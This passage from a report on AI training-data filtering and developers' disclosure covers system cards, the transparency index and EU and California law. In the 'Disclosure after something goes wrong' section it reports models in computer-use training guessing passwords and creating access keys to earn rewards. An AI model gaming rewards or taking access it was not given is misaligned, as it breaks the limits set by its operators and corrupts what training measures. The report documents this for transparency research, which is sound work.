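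The three traits responded differently to changes in the prompts and the teacher, so a single "Gemini" character is unlikely to control them all. This is evidence against the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which Flash identifies itself as Gemini and takes on all of Gemini's traits at once. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how completely their model explains what assistants do.

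Rosser and Lee favour a persona explanation for most of the traits they studied. They suggest that Olmo had already learned one or more assistant characters that give balanced opinions and use structured formatting, and that SFT on almost any assistant-like data elicited them. A stronger test of this explanation would be to predict which traits will appear together, then check whether they do.

### The choice of teacher

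Most filters compare individual answers, but all the answers from one teacher may share traits that aren't obvious in any single answer. If a developer deletes the worst 10% of a teacher's answers, the student still learns from the other 90%. Even unselected answers can change a model's behaviour, as Africa and Mani's control experiment showed.

Students can learn different behaviour from different teachers even when every teacher's answers are correct. *Imprinting* (2026) examines students whose teachers answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions correctly. The students later chose different options in a behavioural scenario that wasn't part of their training. A correctness filter would have passed every teacher's answers.

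A more capable teacher model doesn't necessarily produce a better student. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), researchers trained student models on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on the main test but produced the weakest student, which scored 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, which scored 22.8. The students' reasoning was also about as long as their teachers'. These results are about ability and style rather than values.

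Engels and Nanda's results suggest that developers trying to remove a trait should keep the relevant prompts and have a model without the trait answer them. This requires knowing which prompts are relevant, and the new model may introduce unwanted traits of its own. Still, changing which model answered about 7% of the prompts worked when deleting those prompts did not, so a record of which model wrote each answer may be more useful than a record of which answers a filter removed.

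## What developers disclose about their filters

Outsiders can rarely find out which model wrote the answers in a commercial model's training data, or what rule selected them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. Developers have published little about which prompts they use, how they choose a reward model, or when in training they apply the method. Lambert also knows of no standard explanation of why it works so well.

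### Six accounts of training data

Companies usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is over 200 pages long. Its general account of filtering is one sentence, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". In the same section, Anthropic says post-training aims to produce an assistant that behaves as Claude's constitution describes, but doesn't explain how it chose the training answers.

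OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is just as brief. OpenAI writes that it filtered the data through its "data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. In the overview, it attributes some of the model's better alignment to changes in the pretraining data and in how it graded answers during RL.

The table compares these two cards with four other accounts. "None" means the developer's general description of the training data doesn't include the item.

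| Account | Filters named | Cut-off or rubric | Amount removed or kept | Test of the filter's effect | Refusals, tone or honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Deduplication, classification | None | None | None | Measures refusals, over-refusal and honesty |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | A "data processing pipeline" | None | None | None | Measures refusals, over-refusal and judgemental caveats |
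| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 | Personal information, toxic answers, mistaken identity, duplicates | None | None | Reports a benefit from adding examples of hedging, without figures | Measures factual accuracy |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs, blocks of code | Rules described in words | About 600,000 reasoning examples kept | None for the filters alone | Discusses tone |
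| Djuhera and colleagues | Judge ratings and reward scores | Both stated | About 80,000 of 200,000 examples kept in the trial | Yes, on 14 tests | One test of common misconceptions |
| Olmo 3 | Language rule, duplicate removal and others | Stated, such as 5% Chinese characters | Stated for some filters, such as 66% of web pages | Outside researchers have run some | Outside researchers measured values after each stage |

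Anthropic and OpenAI publish extensive tests of their models' behaviour but very little about their data, so readers can't tell how the data affected the behaviour. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains from answering factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Rewarding only correct answers had the same effect on the models in *TruthRL*. Many other changes in training could also explain the result, and the system card doesn't include enough about the data to identify which one did.

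The wording of these accounts hardly changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, has almost the same sentence about filtering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the November card's training summary either. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card lists deduplication, safety filtering and quality filtering, and calls the instruction data "vetted". The training data entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers to the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company could change its filters substantially between models without readers noticing.

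Developers who release their training data don't always explain how they chose it. Djuhera and colleagues credit the developers of open collections such as Tulu with great progress in transparency, but found too little information about the experiments behind the data mixtures, such as how developers chose each subject's share of the data. Readers can inspect every example in such a collection without learning which alternatives the developers tried.

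### Disclosure after something goes wrong

Developers are more specific when they explain a problem, as OpenAI was about the goblins. Anthropic's card includes another example, from RL tasks in which the model operates a computer. Early in training, staff reading transcripts noticed that some tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password. The model could earn rewards by guessing common passwords or, in more extreme cases, by creating new access keys.

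Anthropic then tested its models on tasks that hadn't shown this fault. Every production model it tested tried to guess login details in 100% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious workarounds in about 20%. The company audited all of its computer-use tasks and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. It removed these from future training until it could improve them.

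This account gives the criterion for removal, the share removed and the behaviour that prompted the change. Anthropic gives none of these for its other data, but the account covers only practice tasks, not written examples. Anthropic also added new tasks to discourage cheating, so comparing this model with its successor won't show how much the removal helped.

Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, draws a similar inference from the filters that Google DeepMind lists for Gemma 4. Nearly everyone removes duplicates, but a developer removes mistaken statements about a model's identity only after someone has looked for them. Lists of filters may therefore show which problems developers have noticed, but they are poor evidence about problems that nobody has looked for.

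### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of a regular assessment led from Stanford University, scores large AI developers on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. It was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about, along with computing power and how people use the finished models.

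Part of the latest fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions, made several harder, and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late. Meta's report on Llama 3 had been unusually open about filters.

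The index is only a rough guide to how open companies are about filtering. One question covers the five largest sources of data from users of a company's products. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero on it, but even a company with full marks might not have revealed how it chose among sampled answers.

### What European law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form from the EU's AI Office. The European Commission began enforcing the rules in August 2026. According to *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the summary is meant under the Act's preamble to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, so it should favor broad coverage over technical detail.

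OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page example of a completed form. The form offers three size ranges for each kind of data, and OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text. Fine-tuning data would be too small to show up in these ranges, since a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to 1 billion tokens, or at most 0.01% of the total. The form also has no separate entry for post-training.

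The form's questions about processing concern copyright and illegal content. To find illegal material, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal ones. Elsewhere in the form, OpenAI mentions quality filtering, safety filtering and deduplication without giving details. In an optional box for other relevant information about data processing, OpenAI entered "N/A".

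The part of the form that covers which models wrote the synthetic data is more useful for studying a model's values. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. A model can pick up traits from the models that wrote its training data, so researchers can use this list to look for the source of a habit. However, OpenAI doesn't give each model's share of the data, and Engels and Nanda's experiments with Gemini suggest that even a 7% share can matter.

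In its summaries, OpenAI names one dataset, a large public collection of web pages called Common Crawl, while the forum post reports that Google names none in its summaries for Gemini 3 and Gemma 4. The summary from Google (2026) for Gemini 3 Pro also covers a family of later models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers can't tell from it whether the data changed between them.

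Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, this must include how the developer selected its data, how it curated the data (by cleaning and filtering, for example), and why it made key design choices. Regulators can ask for much more than the public sees. The annex doesn't specifically require developers to report a filter's threshold or its effect on behaviour, so how useful the documentation is depends partly on how much detail regulators demand.

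### California's law and its limits

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. As Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary covering twelve subjects. These include how they acquired the data, whether it contains copyrighted or private material, whether they used synthetic data, how they cleaned or filtered the data, and the purpose of any cleaning.

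In practice, developers' disclosures have been vague. OpenAI's statement, which Orr cites, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether OpenAI used their work. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

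Orr argues that stricter enforcement wouldn't be enough, because people who know what a dataset contains still don't know why its makers included it or how to contest the decision. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions that affect later ones, then document the process as if it had followed an orderly plan, which hides the alternatives. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that these decisions can favour older, well-connected, English-language institutional sites.

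The argument also applies to the rules for selecting answers. If a developer disclosed that its judge scored answers for detail, readers would need a record of the discussion behind that rule to tell whether the developer wanted long answers or had never considered that the rule would favor them.

Outsiders can learn a lot without knowing a developer's reasons. Because the data was public, Goodfire traced Olmo 2's compliance with harmful requests to particular preference pairs without needing to know why the developers had chosen their rubric. Reasons matter more for deciding who was responsible and whether the choice was justified, which are Orr's main concerns.

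### Why developers publish so little

Developers have given some reasons for withholding information, but rarely for withholding details of their filters in particular. The best-supported reason is commercial secrecy. When Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the alignment section of its system card, it told the model that it didn't want to disclose "competitively sensitive information". In its lawsuit, xAI makes a similar claim about training data in general. It is reasonable to infer that the same concern applies to filters, since a competitor could copy a good rubric with almost no effort. Moonshot AI nevertheless described the rubric it used for Kimi K2, so companies evidently disagree about how much secrecy they need.

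In the same instructions, Anthropic gave two other reasons for leaving things out. It didn't want to draw attention to ways of misusing its models or to publish claims it couldn't support. The second reason may help explain the silence about filters, since a company that has never tested how a filter affects honesty has no well-supported result to publish.

Such tests are expensive because they require training a model with and without the filter. Djuhera and colleagues blame the cost of computing for the lack of careful comparisons between datasets. Cost may also deter the largest companies, but this is an inference, because the researchers are outsiders. Cost doesn't explain why developers leave out thresholds and counts, since they already need these to run the filter.

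Developers can also test filters on a smaller scale. Djuhera and colleagues compared filters on samples of about 10% of each collection, because earlier experiments on Tulu had suggested that samples of this size preserve the main trends. Lambert provides code that fine-tunes one model on answers chosen by a reward model and another on answers chosen at random. If the first does no better, the reward model isn't helping. The code measures accuracy in school mathematics, but developers could make the same comparison for refusals or flattery. They would have to treat the results cautiously, since a small run, like Rosser and Lee's, may not reproduce the behaviour of a full one.

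Developers' wording suggests that they may also see filtering as routine cleaning that needs no explanation. Anthropic mentions "cleaning and filtering" together in a sentence it reuses from card to card, and OpenAI refers to data processing. But the repeated wording fits secrecy equally well, because a company that wanted to reveal nothing would also have reason to reuse a vague sentence.

Sometimes nobody at a company may have a complete account of its filters to publish. Orr's description of improvised decisions suggests this, and Anthropic's experience with computer-use tasks offers some support. Staff had checked new tasks using older models that couldn't find certain ways to cheat. They later improved their checks but didn't apply them to the older tasks. The company discovered the scale of the problem only when it audited every task. A filter that one team wrote for an earlier model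 could likewise stay in use, but there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

The last explanation is legal risk. Orr argues that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to reveal less about their datasets. This is Orr's interpretation of their incentives, not a company's admission. Legal risk explains secrecy about sources better than secrecy about filters, because publishing a minimum helpfulness score wouldn't reveal whose writing a company used. A full account of where the candidate answers came from might be riskier, for instance if it showed that a company had trained on a competitor's answers.

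### Whether fuller disclosure would help

The main objection to fuller disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. Developers may spend months refining a rubric, and publishing it would give competitors the benefit of that work. Publishing before-and-after counts, as OpenAI did for its image filters in 2022, would help competitors much less, because the counts don't reveal the classifiers or rubrics.

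Disclosure could also make filters easier to evade. Someone who knew which phrases a filter searches for could write harmful text without them and put it where a developer is likely to collect it. Exact phrase lists and thresholds would help far more with this than a statement that a filter had halved the share of refusals. Developers could publish a filter's overall effects and keep its detailed rules private.

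A stronger objection is that readers couldn't predict a model's behaviour even from a complete description of its filters. Rosser and Lee had all of their training data and still failed to remove most traits by deleting the examples they suspected. Testing the finished model is more direct, so on this view the behavioural tests in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards are already more informative than a list of thresholds would be.

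But tests catch only the problems that developers think to test for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. With records of how the data had changed, it might have noticed the problem earlier, or at least found the cause faster. Predicting a model's behaviour from its data is also difficult, partly because researchers rarely have access to the two together. Much of the evidence about how particular examples affect values comes from the Olmo models, whose developers published both. If more developers did so, researchers could find out which statistics are worth collecting.

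Some details about filters may be too sensitive to publish but suitable to share with an auditor who agrees to keep them confidential. Anthropic already lets outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training. It could go further by also giving auditors the records of its filters. European regulators' power to request documentation provides a legal basis for similar disclosure.

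Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos 5 as a reviewer gives some idea of what confidential access can add. The model could read many of the company's internal discussions, and Anthropic published the model's review. The review judged the draft card accurate, but noted that the company had internally grouped one reported incident with two others that the card covers only in general terms, a connection readers couldn't have learned from the card alone. Anthropic replied that it needed other organisations' permission to describe those two.

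That review covered safety findings, not training data, and Anthropic had both built the reviewer and written its instructions. An independent auditor would be more credible. An auditor who could see the answers before and after each filter could check a developer's published counts and add categories the developer had left out, without making the rubric public.
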